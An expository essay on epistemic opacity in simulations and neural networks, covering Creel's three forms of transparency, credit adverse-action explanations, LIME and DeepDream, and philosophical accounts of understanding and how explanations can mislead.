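# Transparency and Understanding in Complex Computational Systems, and How Explanations Can Mislead

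## Opaque systems and the attempts to explain them

A computational system is opaque to a person who does not know how it produces its results. Lenders, doctors and scientists rely on many systems that are opaque to them, including large simulations and artificial intelligence (AI) models. Computer scientists have developed various methods for explaining what such systems do. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how a person can feel that they understand a system after receiving an explanation, yet still be unable to predict what it would do in a slightly different case.

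Consumer credit is an everyday example. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific reasons, or notice of the right to receive them. A letter might list four reasons, such as length of residence, age of automobile, outstanding debt and recent credit inquiries. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets out what the list must contain. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the car was a principal reason, the lender must list it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

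Lenders also have some choice in how they pick the reasons. Under one permitted method, the lender compares the applicant with people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below their average. Another permitted method compares the applicant with all applicants, which can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant earned 20 points for residence and 20 for debt. If people near the pass mark average 30 for residence and 25 for debt, the applicant falls short by 10 points on residence and 5 on debt, so the letter lists residence first. If applicants as a whole average 28 and 35, the same applicant falls short by 8 and 15, and the letter lists debt first.

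So the applicant learns which factors did most to lower the score, relative to a comparison group that the letter need not name. Neither the applicant nor a loan officer who has only the letter can tell how far short the score fell, or whether another year at the same address would have changed the outcome. The officer can look these things up if the bank uses a traditional scorecard, which is a table of points, but a neural network has no such table, even though the letter could be identical. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight* on adverse action notices acknowledged that lenders may have questions about compliance when an AI decision rests on "complex interrelationships", and pointed to the latitude over "how or why" as a source of flexibility. The CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms in 2022 and withdrew it on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

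### Programs, simulations and neural networks

A scorecard is a small program. Whoever decided that five years at one address should earn 30 points could defend the figure or admit to guessing it. Much larger programs also consist of instructions that people wrote for a purpose, and a competent reader with enough time can usually work out what each part is for.

In the narrow sense defined by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a computer simulation is a program that computes the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Programmers divide continuous equations into small intervals of time and space, and the computer calculates each state from the one before. People wrote the instructions, but it is often hard to predict the outcome by reading them. This can be true even of very small simulations. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model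 of segregation has squares of two colours on a chessboard, each assigned a preference about how many of its neighbours share its colour. Schelling found that even mild preferences led to complete segregation after several rounds. Climate scientists use much larger simulations called general circulation models, which combine equations for the flow of air and water with many sub-models for processes, such as cloud formation, that are too small for the model's grid.

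Programmers choose how to arrange a neural network's simple units in layers and write the procedure that trains it, but nobody writes the rule that turns its inputs into outputs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on the total, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on past cases, which for a lender would be old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them.

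An analyst can print every weight in the finished network and redo every multiplication, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean. On a simple scorecard the total is a sum, so if an extra year of residence earns two points, it does so regardless of the applicant's debts. A single network unit might instead compute max(0, *r* − *d*), where *r* stands for residence and *d* for debt on some suitable scale. For an applicant with *r* = 5 and *d* = 2, one more year of residence raises the output from 3 to 4. For an applicant with *r* = 2 and *d* = 5, it changes nothing, because the output stays at zero. This is easy to see in one unit, but in a network with thousands of units, each layer working on the outputs of the last, the effect of a year's residence may depend on everything else in the application, through intermediate quantities that nobody chose or named. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity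 of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes the same problem in research, where the features that a network constructs may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this "representational opacity".

### Secrecy, lack of training and size

People use the phrase "black box" for several situations that need different remedies. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in a 2016 article on machine learning, and *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, summarises them. The first is intentional concealment, as when a bank keeps its scoring model secret, and disclosure would end it. The second, which Burrell called technical illiteracy, arises when the bank publishes the model but an applicant lacks the technical knowledge to read it. Training or an expert adviser would help. In the third, which *Data over dialogue* calls cognitive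 mismatch, even the bank's own data scientist, who can inspect the whole network and knows the mathematics, may be unable to say why the bank refused a particular applicant. Training the model involves optimising over a very large number of dimensions at once, and the result need not suit what Burrell called "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights to go through. An operating system with millions of lines of code would also be too much for one reader, but its engineers divided it into named parts with specific functions, so a team can split up the reading, and someone interested only in printing can ignore most of it.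 More time and more people help less with a neural network, because nobody assigned functions to its parts.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel deals only with opacity that troubles skilled creators and users, leaving aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training. This kind of opacity was also the first to interest philosophers of science, some years before neural networks became common.

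### Humphreys' definitions

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys wrote that the relation between the initial and final states of many simulations is "epistemically opaque". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes his reason, that "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". On this account, transparency is the ability to break the process between input and output into separate steps that are sound by the standards of the science, both individually and in combination.

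Humphreys gave a more general definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* exactly when X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at *t*. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Greif describes this as the earliest and most frequently cited definition in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*.

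The definition is relative to a person and a time. A scorecard can be opaque to the applicant and transparent to the analyst who designed it, and the applicant may come to understand it after studying a copy. The definition is also strict, since a process is still opaque to someone who knows nine of its ten relevant elements. Which elements are relevant depends on what the person wants to know. Carlos Zednik develops this point in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), arguing that many kinds of explanation are legitimate but not all are equally useful to a given person. An applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, while a regulator may want to know whether the applicant's sex affected the score.

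Ramón Alvarado has objected that the general definition covers too much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, bookbinding is opaque in this sense to many people at many times, which tells us nothing specific to bookbinding. Essential opacity is a narrower idea, because more time or teaching cannot remove it. It still depends on the kind of knower, and Humphreys considered the possibility of a computer-based science that AI systems could follow and humans could not. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that even this account is incomplete, because some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from limits in the skill, practices or nature of the people involved.

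Humphreys argued in the 2004 book that where opacity cannot be eliminated, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He thought scientists should instead improve their models by trial and error and treat the connection between a model and its solutions as a black box.

### Lenhard and Winsberg on climate models

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg came to a similar view in 2010 by studying how climate scientists build their models. They were concerned with what they called analytic understanding, the ability to identify how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their argument in detail before disputing it.

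They gave three reasons why climate scientists lack it. The sub-models for air, ocean, ice and so on interact throughout a run, so the output is not a combination of results that each one reached separately. Lenhard and Winsberg called this "fuzzy" modularity. Modellers also add kludges, which are local fixes that make the whole model work better but have no theoretical justification. A kludge may work well, but, as Creel puts it, one cannot explain its success by saying that it represents the formation of raindrops more accurately. Finally, later parts of the model come to depend on earlier ones, kludges included, which limits what modellers can change afterwards. If this is right, a comparison with observations tests only the model as a whole, which philosophers call confirmation holism.

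Lenhard and Winsberg also had some evidence from practice. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project compared the output of many climate models, partly in the hope of tracing their strengths and weaknesses to particular components. According to a 1998 review, the project had revealed errors that nobody could explain, and Lenhard and Winsberg reported that the aim had almost disappeared from the proposals for a later project. They concluded that this form of transparency was out of reach for some complex climate models and that scientists ought not to seek it. Their pessimism about finding out why a model does well or badly is compatible with using climate models. They expected lasting differences between the forecasts of different models.

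O'Loughlin's main counterexample comes from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Scientists there found that their model's surface temperatures were too high when they used new emissions data. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the components that produce clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that this does not establish exactly how much the clouds contributed. But O'Loughlin observes that no diagnosis could meet so strict a standard, and that they would then have had no reason to look at evidence from practice. They had also granted that modellers tracked down some errors. O'Loughlin adds that Lenhard and Winsberg's examples come from comparisons among dozens of models, where knowledge of each is spread over many institutions, and that this may explain the failures better than the complexity of any single model.

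The claim that climate scientists can never trace an error to its source therefore looks too strong, though tracing one can take hundreds of runs and still give an incomplete answer. The 300 runs were informative partly because the model had a component for clouds that scientists could vary. *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* tells AI researchers in climate science that simulations have earned trust because their users can sometimes attribute a success or failure to a specific component. A standard neural network has no component that its designers built to represent clouds. Creel replies to Humphreys and to Lenhard and Winsberg that partial transparency is often available, and worth having, where full transparency is not.

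### Terms and kinds of explanation

Researchers use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Some reserve "interpretable" for models simple enough to read, while others apply it to any model that comes with an explanation. Greif finds "opacity" ambiguous in two further ways. It may refer to a system's computations or to how its model relates to the world, and writers treat it sometimes as a property of the system and sometimes as a situation a person is in.

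In this report, transparency means a person's knowledge, or ready access to knowledge, of how a system produces its results, and opacity means the lack of it. An inherently interpretable model is one simple enough for people to read directly. Explainable AI, or XAI, covers methods that explain AI models to people. Many of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that they are produced after the fact for a model that wasn't built to be readable. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what drove the model's output, so even a perfectly clear explanation can be unfaithful.

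Most of the explanations that people now receive or study come from five approaches. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to one output, for instance −12 for length of residence, −7 for debt and +4 for income. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods of this type. The lender's letter resembles a feature attribution without the numbers.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with $3,000 less debt, you would have received the loan". Usually many different changes would have been enough, so the method's designer has to decide which to report.

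A lender can also avoid the need for a post hoc explanation by using an inherently interpretable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of if-then rules. The model is then its own explanation, though it may take some effort to read, and more as rules are added.

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can give reasons for their answers in ordinary prose when a user asks, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Both are outputs of the model, and they may or may not match the computation that led to the answer.

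Other researchers analyse the network's internals. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to identify the computations a trained network performs, often by looking for patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept and altering them to see how the output changes. In a lender's network, for example, they might find a pattern that seems to track financial stability, strengthen it, and check whether the network then approves applicants it had refused.

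## Creel's three forms of transparency

Before she became a philosopher, Creel worked on software for satellite terminals at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The systems there had too much code for any one person to keep in mind. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Outgoing Postdoc Spotlight*, she began to ask what someone would need to know about such a system to find it trustworthy. In her 2020 paper, she answers that they might need any of three kinds of knowledge, and that having one does not guarantee having the others.

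Creel first argues that transparency is worth wanting. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions that the detectors register each second. Physicists have considered using neural networks for this, which are faster, but they could not then reconstruct why the software had discarded a collision. Creel thinks they are right to be uneasy, for two reasons. On several leading accounts, a scientific explanation has to identify parts and the causal relations between them, and a black box hides both. Transparency also helps people find artifacts, by which she means behaviour that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. Scientists often cannot check a large computation by hand, so they need some access to how it produced its result.

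### Functional transparency

A person has functional transparency when they know which algorithm a program carries out. Creel also describes this as knowing the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. An algorithm is an abstract procedure that many different programs can carry out.

Some programs lack this kind of transparency because no person designed the algorithm. In genetic programming, programmers assemble programs from a large pool of fragments and run each program on a task. They keep the programs that do best, randomly swap fragments among them and alter some fragments, then run the new generation. After many rounds, the best program may work well using a procedure too long and unintuitive for anyone to follow. People may still know what class of algorithm it belongs to.

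Climate models can be functionally opaque too, even though people write them by hand. Creel argues that a model's kludges, the local fixes that Lenhard and Winsberg described, may change what its algorithm is. A scientist who has studied the model's published equations may therefore not know the algorithm that the program carries out.

Creel notes in a footnote that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that adjusts the weights during training and whatever procedure the trained network ends up following. Functional transparency covers both, and she encourages other researchers to subdivide it. Engineers can write down the training algorithm in full and still be puzzled by it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that one can prove that training a simple linear model will arrive at a unique solution, but no such guarantee exists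 for deep networks. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "learning opacity" and notes that it affects even designers with full access to the learning process.

### Structural transparency

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. It requires understanding how the code as written produces the result, not just being able to read the code.

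Creel gives the example of a programmer who calls a ready-made Python routine to integrate a function. The routine may accept her data and return a number, but treat the data differently than she expected. She can then check every line of her own program without finding the error, because it comes from a mismatch between her expectations and code that other people wrote.

Her larger example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which uses the positions and shapes of galaxies to estimate quantities such as the density of matter in the universe. Creel writes that the survey's scientists implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and that comparing the results exposed errors cosmologists hadn't known about. The paper she cites, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), gives a somewhat different account. The scientists compared two analysis pipelines, CosmoSIS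 and CosmoLike. CosmoSIS calls CAMB to calculate how matter clusters at different scales, and CosmoLike calls CLASS. Comparing the pipelines "uncovered actual coding errors", but the paper does not say that any were in CLASS or CAMB.

Her point still holds after this correction. A disagreement between two final results shows that something is wrong but not where, so the team also compared intermediate results, such as distances and growth factors. They varied 27 parameters one at a time. The first few rounds exposed the coding errors, but the team still had to check how accurately each pipeline integrated functions and read values from look-up tables. Even so, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* records that CLASS and CAMB used the same fitting formula for part of the calculation, so a mistake in that formula would have affected both pipelines without making their results disagree.

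*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its inner workings, as long as other methods provide independent checks. The survey's experience is compatible with this, but access to the pipelines' inner workings also let the team look for the cause when the two disagreed.

### Run transparency

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel's hardware example is a telescope that hangs from a balloon and measures the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Powerful cosmic rays can strike the electronics and flip a stored 0 to a 1, which corrupts the data. Nobody could discover this by reading the program, because the program contains no mistake. Engineers protect the telescopes with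 circuits that are less susceptible to flips and can detect and repair any that occur.

Creel's data example is the recidivism score, which some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. These scores often draw on a person's number of prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, that number is skewed before the program uses it. A defence lawyer might obtain the formula and the code, see that neither mentions race, and miss the problem. She writes that finding it requires knowing how people collected the data, how the data are distributed and how the software uses them.

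A detailed enough record of the run would show the flipped bit. It would also show the number of arrests, but only someone who knew about policing could tell what was wrong with that number.

### Why following every step is not enough

Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if one could slow it down and examine each step. Creel replies that speed is not really the problem, since a programmer can read the logs after a run. Size is a more serious obstacle, because checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. Given enough time, though, anyone could trace the execution of any program, so if tracing were sufficient for transparency, no program would be opaque in principle. Someone who traced every step might still not know how the steps interact or how much each one contributed to the result.

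Under Lipton's test, a model is "simulatable" if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation needed for a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that a model may have a few easy paths and many difficult ones. It would be odd to call a whole program transparent because someone had traced the one path that leads straight to an error message.

A decision tree shows how large the difference can be. If each loan applicant answers ten yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to a different next question, the tree contains 1,023 questions, but a clerk can follow one applicant through it by reading only ten. Lipton had anticipated part of this objection. He observed that a tree's size can grow much faster than the time needed for one prediction, and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the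 other on the work needed for a single case. Creel's objection applies to the second subtype.

For Creel, structural transparency means knowing the parts of a program and how they relate, which software engineers sometimes show in an architecture diagram. She doesn't require a person to trace every path through the program, because the possible inputs are infinite and the person would already need a map of the code to know that the traced paths covered everything.

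In a neural network the parts are so small and numerous that even a complete description of them explains little. Creel begins with the perceptron, a design from 1958 in which an output unit returns 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In a simple case, the rule the unit follows is easy to work out from its weights and threshold. Suppose it has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, both with a weight of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it returns 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes OR.

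Suppose a small network contains both units. It subtracts the AND unit's output from the OR unit's output and returns 1 if the difference exceeds 0.5. For the inputs 1 and 0, the OR unit returns 1, the AND unit returns 0 and the network returns 1. This trace is complete and correct, but a plain OR would have given the same answer. The two differ only when both inputs are 1, in which case the network returns 0. The network therefore returns 1 only when exactly one input is 1, a rule nobody could establish from the result of that one trace or from either unit alone. This network has only four cases to check, but one with 30 inputs would have more than a billion.

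Creel makes a similar argument about networks with thousands of units. Someone who had all the weights and a new image could calculate every unit's response and predict how the network would classify the image. They would still not know why the network classifies images successfully, how much each unit contributed, or why a different network might classify the same images differently. They would lack functional transparency because they would know how the code computes the answer but not what algorithm the network had learned.

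### Do the three forms come apart?

Creel concludes from examples like these that a person can have any one of the three forms of transparency without the others. The programmer who calls the integration routine knows the algorithm but not the code that carries it out, while the person with the network's weights knows the code but not the algorithm. A criminologist could know exactly how a city's arrest records came about without ever having seen the formula that uses them. Humphreys had expected that decomposing a process into steps would also provide an explicit algorithm, but Creel argues that the first does not guarantee the second.

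The case for structural transparency without functional transparency is the weakest. If structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, it is hard to see how someone could have it without knowing the algorithm. The neural network is an example only if knowing its units, weights and connections is enough for structural transparency. That is less than Creel's own definition requires, but she seems to allow it, since she writes that with smaller networks it is possible "in this sense" to know how the code instantiates the algorithm.

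Creel also disputes Lenhard and Winsberg's criterion of analytic understanding, which concerned the contributions of sub-models. She treats it as a version of structural transparency and argues that it would not provide high-level understanding. Her example is Ray Fair's 1978 model of elections, in which a strong economy gets the party in power re-elected. One can attribute the model's successful predictions to its economic component without knowing why the economy has this effect.

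This supports a narrower conclusion than the one she draws. Fair's model is a statistical equation, so a trained reader can follow the computation but still not know why voters behave as they do. The example shows that a person can know which part of a model makes it succeed without understanding what it models. Lenhard and Winsberg were instead asking whether climate scientists can find out why their own programs succeed or fail.

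### A diagnosis explained by LIME

Creel then applies the three forms to two methods that computer scientists already use. The first is LIME, which she discusses in the context of medical diagnosis. A diagnostic system may weigh hundreds or thousands of small factors in a patient's record and return "flu" without a reason. LIME runs the system on inputs similar to that record, without examining its internal workings, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The doctor gets a list of the three or four factors that mattered most, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue.

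She counts this as a type of functional transparency. LIME supplies the parts of the algorithm used in this particular decision, she writes, though not the whole algorithm. The list can also expose strange correlations. If toe injuries appeared among the reasons for diagnosing short-sightedness, a doctor would have cause to suspect a fault. A list of the system's actual steps would be useless to the doctor, though engineers might use it to find other faults.

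Yet Creel also writes that the system does not decide in the way the list implies, because it never builds a short linear model of symptoms. Near the end of the paper, she says LIME "wraps an ersatz explanation around the true functioning of the program". It is not obvious how an ersatz explanation can also be a form of transparency.

Whether someone has functional transparency can depend on which of Creel's two descriptions of it one uses. Consider two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050, and they would return the same result as each other for any other upper limit, but they follow different algorithms. Someone who knows the formula can predict what either program will return. They have functional transparency for both programs if it means knowing a rule that links inputs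 to outputs, but only for the second if it means knowing which algorithm the program carries out.

LIME can provide only the weaker kind of knowledge, and only for cases close to the patient in question. On that reading, Creel's remarks are consistent. The doctor can use LIME's list of symptoms to ask whether the diagnosis depends on sensible ones. The list gives the doctor no reason to think that the system looks for sneezing and then for a headache, or that the same symptoms would determine the diagnosis of a very different patient. However, Creel defines "functional transparency" as knowledge of the algorithm, which sounds like much more than the doctor has.

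The doctor's question may not have an exact answer, because a network with thousands of interacting factors may contain nothing that corresponds to "the three symptoms it relied on". Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, define a system as transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can settle that person's legitimate questions. They argue that when the structure cannot settle a question, an explanation method may still produce an answer, but it will be approximate at best and misleading at worst.

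### Dumbbells with arms attached

The second case is DeepDream, a Google tool that generates pictures from a network trained to recognise objects. In Creel's description, researchers started with an image of random noise, made two random modifications and used the network to determine which was closer to a dumbbell. They repeated this until a picture emerged. The pictures contained dumbbells of several sizes, but also the forearms and biceps lifting them. Evidently, the network was more likely to classify an image as a dumbbell if it contained an arm.

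The researchers treated the arms as an artifact. They wrote that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", and that perhaps it had never been shown one without an arm. Creel questions whether the arms are a mistake, since people make dumbbells to lift them and a lifting arm might reasonably belong to the concept. She concludes that calling something an artifact is partly a decision about what the category should include. Relying on arms would do little harm in a program that sorts photographs of people exercising, but would be a serious fault in one that counts a shop's stock.

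Creel classes the method as a source of run transparency, on the grounds that it revealed how many arms there were in the training photographs. This is debatable. The pictures directly show which features raise the trained network's score, which is a fact about the learned algorithm and so would be a matter of functional transparency. The researchers inferred what the training photographs contained, and qualified the inference with "maybe". Someone would have to check the photographs to confirm it, because a network might come to favour arms even if it had seen some dumbbells lying on the floor, provided that arms were common enough in the other photographs.

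The pictures also did not show which units in the network were responsible, since many units respond to slightly different aspects of an arm or a dumbbell. Researchers typically respond to this problem by retraining the network, for instance with more pictures of dumbbells without arms, instead of altering particular units. Creel takes this as evidence against Lenhard and Winsberg's criterion, because people can find and remove an artifact without tracing it to a component.

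### Mistaking one form for another

Creel presents both cases as successes. Her paper defends partial transparency and advises people to seek the form that suits their task. She does not argue that transparency creates false understanding.

Creel's distinctions help to explain how explanations can mislead. If the three forms are independent, someone can have one and wrongly assume they have another. A climate scientist who knows the published equations may assume that the code follows them, despite years of ad hoc fixes. An auditor may read every line of a recidivism program, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the scores are fair without asking where the arrest data came from. A doctor may mistake LIME's list of features for the procedure that produced the diagnosis. What these people know is true as far as it goes, so checking it again would not reveal the mistake, which is in what they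 inferred from it.

Differences in terminology make such mistakes easier. Brännström and colleagues also use the word "structural", but for questions that one can answer using a model of how information flows through a whole decision process. They note that for computational components this is often closer to Creel's functional transparency than to her structural transparency. They deliberately leave aside whether the person receiving an answer can understand it, whereas Creel's three forms are all kinds of knowledge that a person has. A report could therefore correctly call a hiring system "structurally transparent" in their sense even if none of the report's readers understood the system's code.

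In her doctoral dissertation, *Opening the Black Box*, Creel (2021) came closer to saying that an explanation can mislead. She considered explanations that highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to the output, and compared two strategies for explaining why deep learning succeeds. To choose between them, she drew an analogy with the renormalization group, a set of techniques physicists use to work out which small-scale details of a material make no difference to its large-scale behaviour. On what she calls the coarse-graining strategy, highlighting the influential parts will mislead unless it is accompanied by explanations of why the remaining parts are irrelevant and why the output is stable when the input changes slightly.

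The unit in the lender's network that computes max(0, *r* − *d*) from residence *r* and debt *d* can illustrate both requirements. For the applicant with *r* = 2 and *d* = 5, the output stayed at 0 after an extra year of residence, so an explanation might leave residence out. But residence is irrelevant here only because the debt is so large, and it would begin to count if the applicant paid off enough of that debt. Another applicant, with *r* = 4.9 and *d* = 5, also receives 0, and a tiny increase in residence changes nothing, but an increase of 0.5 would raise the output to 0.4. The same explanation would fit both applicants, although the second is much closer to the point at which residence matters.

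This requirement bears on the credit the 2020 paper gave to LIME. A list of the three or four most important symptoms shows a doctor which parts of a patient's record were influential. By the standard of Creel's dissertation, the doctor would also need to know why the rest of the record made no difference, and whether a slightly different record would have led to the same diagnosis.

### How a network learns and what it has learned

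Creel left it to others to subdivide functional transparency for machine learning. In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge proposed a distinction that divides it, between two dimensions of opacity he called h-opacity and w-opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises these as opacity about how a deep neural network learns and opacity about what it learns. An engineer who understood exactly how training adjusts the weights would have reduced h-opacity, but might still face w-opacity because they didn't know which patterns in the data the finished network depends on.

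Researchers can sometimes investigate what a network has learned while ignoring how it learned it. In 2018 Chang and colleagues did this with networks that distinguished signs of a hypothetical new particle from background events. They reweighted the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried information, and measured how far performance dropped. For one version of the particle, removing information about its mass alone destroyed the network's ability to tell signal from background. For another version, the network retained some ability until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the resulting particles fly apart. They could conclude, without examining the network's weights, that it had been using mass and angle.

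The method worked because the physicists already knew which quantities might matter. The data came from simulations they understood well. If a network found a pattern physicists had no concept for, nobody would know which quantity to remove.

In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* (2026), Gim used Boge's distinction to argue that explanation methods differ in what they explain. According to Gim, many of them deal mainly with the visibility of the computation and leave the network's learned structure largely unresolved. Gim concludes that strong trust based on an explanation requires access to the learned structures that produce the output, and that a good record of prediction cannot substitute for that access.

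This is compatible with the argument that astronomers may rely on opaque methods, because their confidence comes from independent checks and not from an explanation. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic system because it has performed well in trials is also relying on independent checks. But if the doctor trusts it because LIME's list of symptoms looks medically sensible, that trust depends on the explanation, and by Gim's standard the doctor would need to know whether the network had learned anything that corresponds to the list.

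## What it takes to understand a system

Suppose a lender's scorecard adds two points for each year at the same address, subtracts one point for each $1,000 of debt, and requires 50 points to pass. An applicant scores 40 and receives a letter naming debt as the main reason for her refusal. Until she opens the letter, she has the information but has learned nothing from it. After reading it, she knows that the lender counted her debt against her and, in a limited sense, why it refused her. If she also knows how the points work, she can tell that she would have passed with $10,000 less debt, five more years at her address, or $6,000 less debt and two more years there.

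Philosophers usually reserve the word "understanding" for something like this last state. A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts knowing an isolated fact like this with understanding, which involves grasping connections. Even understanding why a cup of coffee spilled requires connecting the spill to something else, such as a knee that knocked the table.

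### Understanding as an ability

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability that consists of knowing what depends on what. He draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The applicant who knows how the points work can answer far more of these questions than the one who has only read the letter.

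People can show this ability by controlling a thing, as a mechanic does when repairing an engine. When they cannot intervene, as with a distant star, they can show it by predicting what will happen. Some people can do both but cannot put what they know into words, so Ylikoski adds that scientific understanding requires explaining, which means stating the principles involved.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Other things being equal, a mechanic who can repair more kinds of failure understands the engine better, and a forecaster understands the weather better if their forecasts are more precise and cover a wider range of conditions. But there may be no single scale. One person may know a computer's software and another its hardware, and Ylikoski advises asking which aspects each understands. *Explicating objectual understanding* proposes three other measures: how well a person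 can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. A climate scientist might use a model fluently but have little evidence that it is accurate.

Ylikoski accepts that people may need a mental model of a thing to understand it, but he thinks others judge that model by what the person can do. He does not include the feeling of having understood in this test, and people can have that feeling without the ability.

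Some abilities don't seem to count as understanding. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, points out that good eyesight is an ability, but having sharper eyes doesn't make someone understand more. He argues that practical understanding requires skills, which people learn and can deliberately control, such as a radiologist's skill in finding tumours on an X-ray. The radiologist may have this skill without being able to describe a method. That would be enough for Stuart, but it would not meet the standard Ylikoski sets for science.

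### Theories that people can use

A theory can be accurate and still be of little use to the people who have it. The philosopher Henk de Regt, in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they explain it with an intelligible theory, meaning one they have the skills to use fruitfully. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* describes the test he proposes for physics and similar sciences, which is whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed jar will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

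Whether a theory meets the standard for understanding depends on who is using it and when. In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2005) made their account depend on context so that it would fit the history of science. Lord Kelvin, for example, thought the test of understanding in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model, but quantum theory later made that standard untenable.

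De Regt's and Ylikoski's accounts both rely on what people can do, but de Regt asks whether a theory suits its users' skills. This makes intelligibility relative to a person, much as opacity is in Humphreys' definition. However, de Regt also requires an explanation to be consistent and to fit the observations, so one that everyone finds easy to use but that predicts the wrong results does not qualify.

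### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

Many philosophers of science think that understanding why something happened is simply knowing its causes. Grimm (2014) defends this view in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, with the qualification that the person primarily grasps the relationship in the world, and only secondarily a true statement about it. The loan applicant could memorize the sentence "debt lowered your score" without grasping how her score varies with her debt.

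If understanding is a kind of knowledge, being right by luck should not count as understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig thought it could. He imagined a reader who happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanches from a shelf of unreliable ones. He thought she would understand why the Comanches dominated the southern plains, although she would not know why. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) responds with the example of a blacksmith who puts chestnuts on a very hot anvil and times his hammer to touch each one just as the heat bursts it. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer shatters the nut. A passer-by who sees only this blow correctly says that the hammer shattered the nut, but she would have been wrong on almost any other day. Grimm denies that she understands why the nut shattered.

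The same thing could happen with an explanation of an AI system. A tool might list medically plausible symptoms regardless of what the network relied on. If the list happens to be right for one patient, the doctor can correctly say what would have changed the diagnosis. She may understand this diagnosis on Kvanvig's view, but she does not on Grimm's. The disagreement matters less in practice if one tests the doctor on many patients, because she would soon give wrong answers.

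### Whether an explanation has to be true

Some false explanations clearly fail. In another of Grimm's examples, someone finds a warm refrigerator unplugged and concludes that this is why it stopped. It had actually short-circuited, and somebody unplugged it for fear of fire. The person feels that they understand, but the refrigerator still won't work if they plug it back in.

Science also uses explanations that scientists know are false in some respects. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. It implies that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles the pressure, which is nearly correct for a thin gas. Catherine Elgin argues that such idealisations can produce understanding because they depart from the truth. A full description of every molecule would make the pattern that the law describes harder to see.

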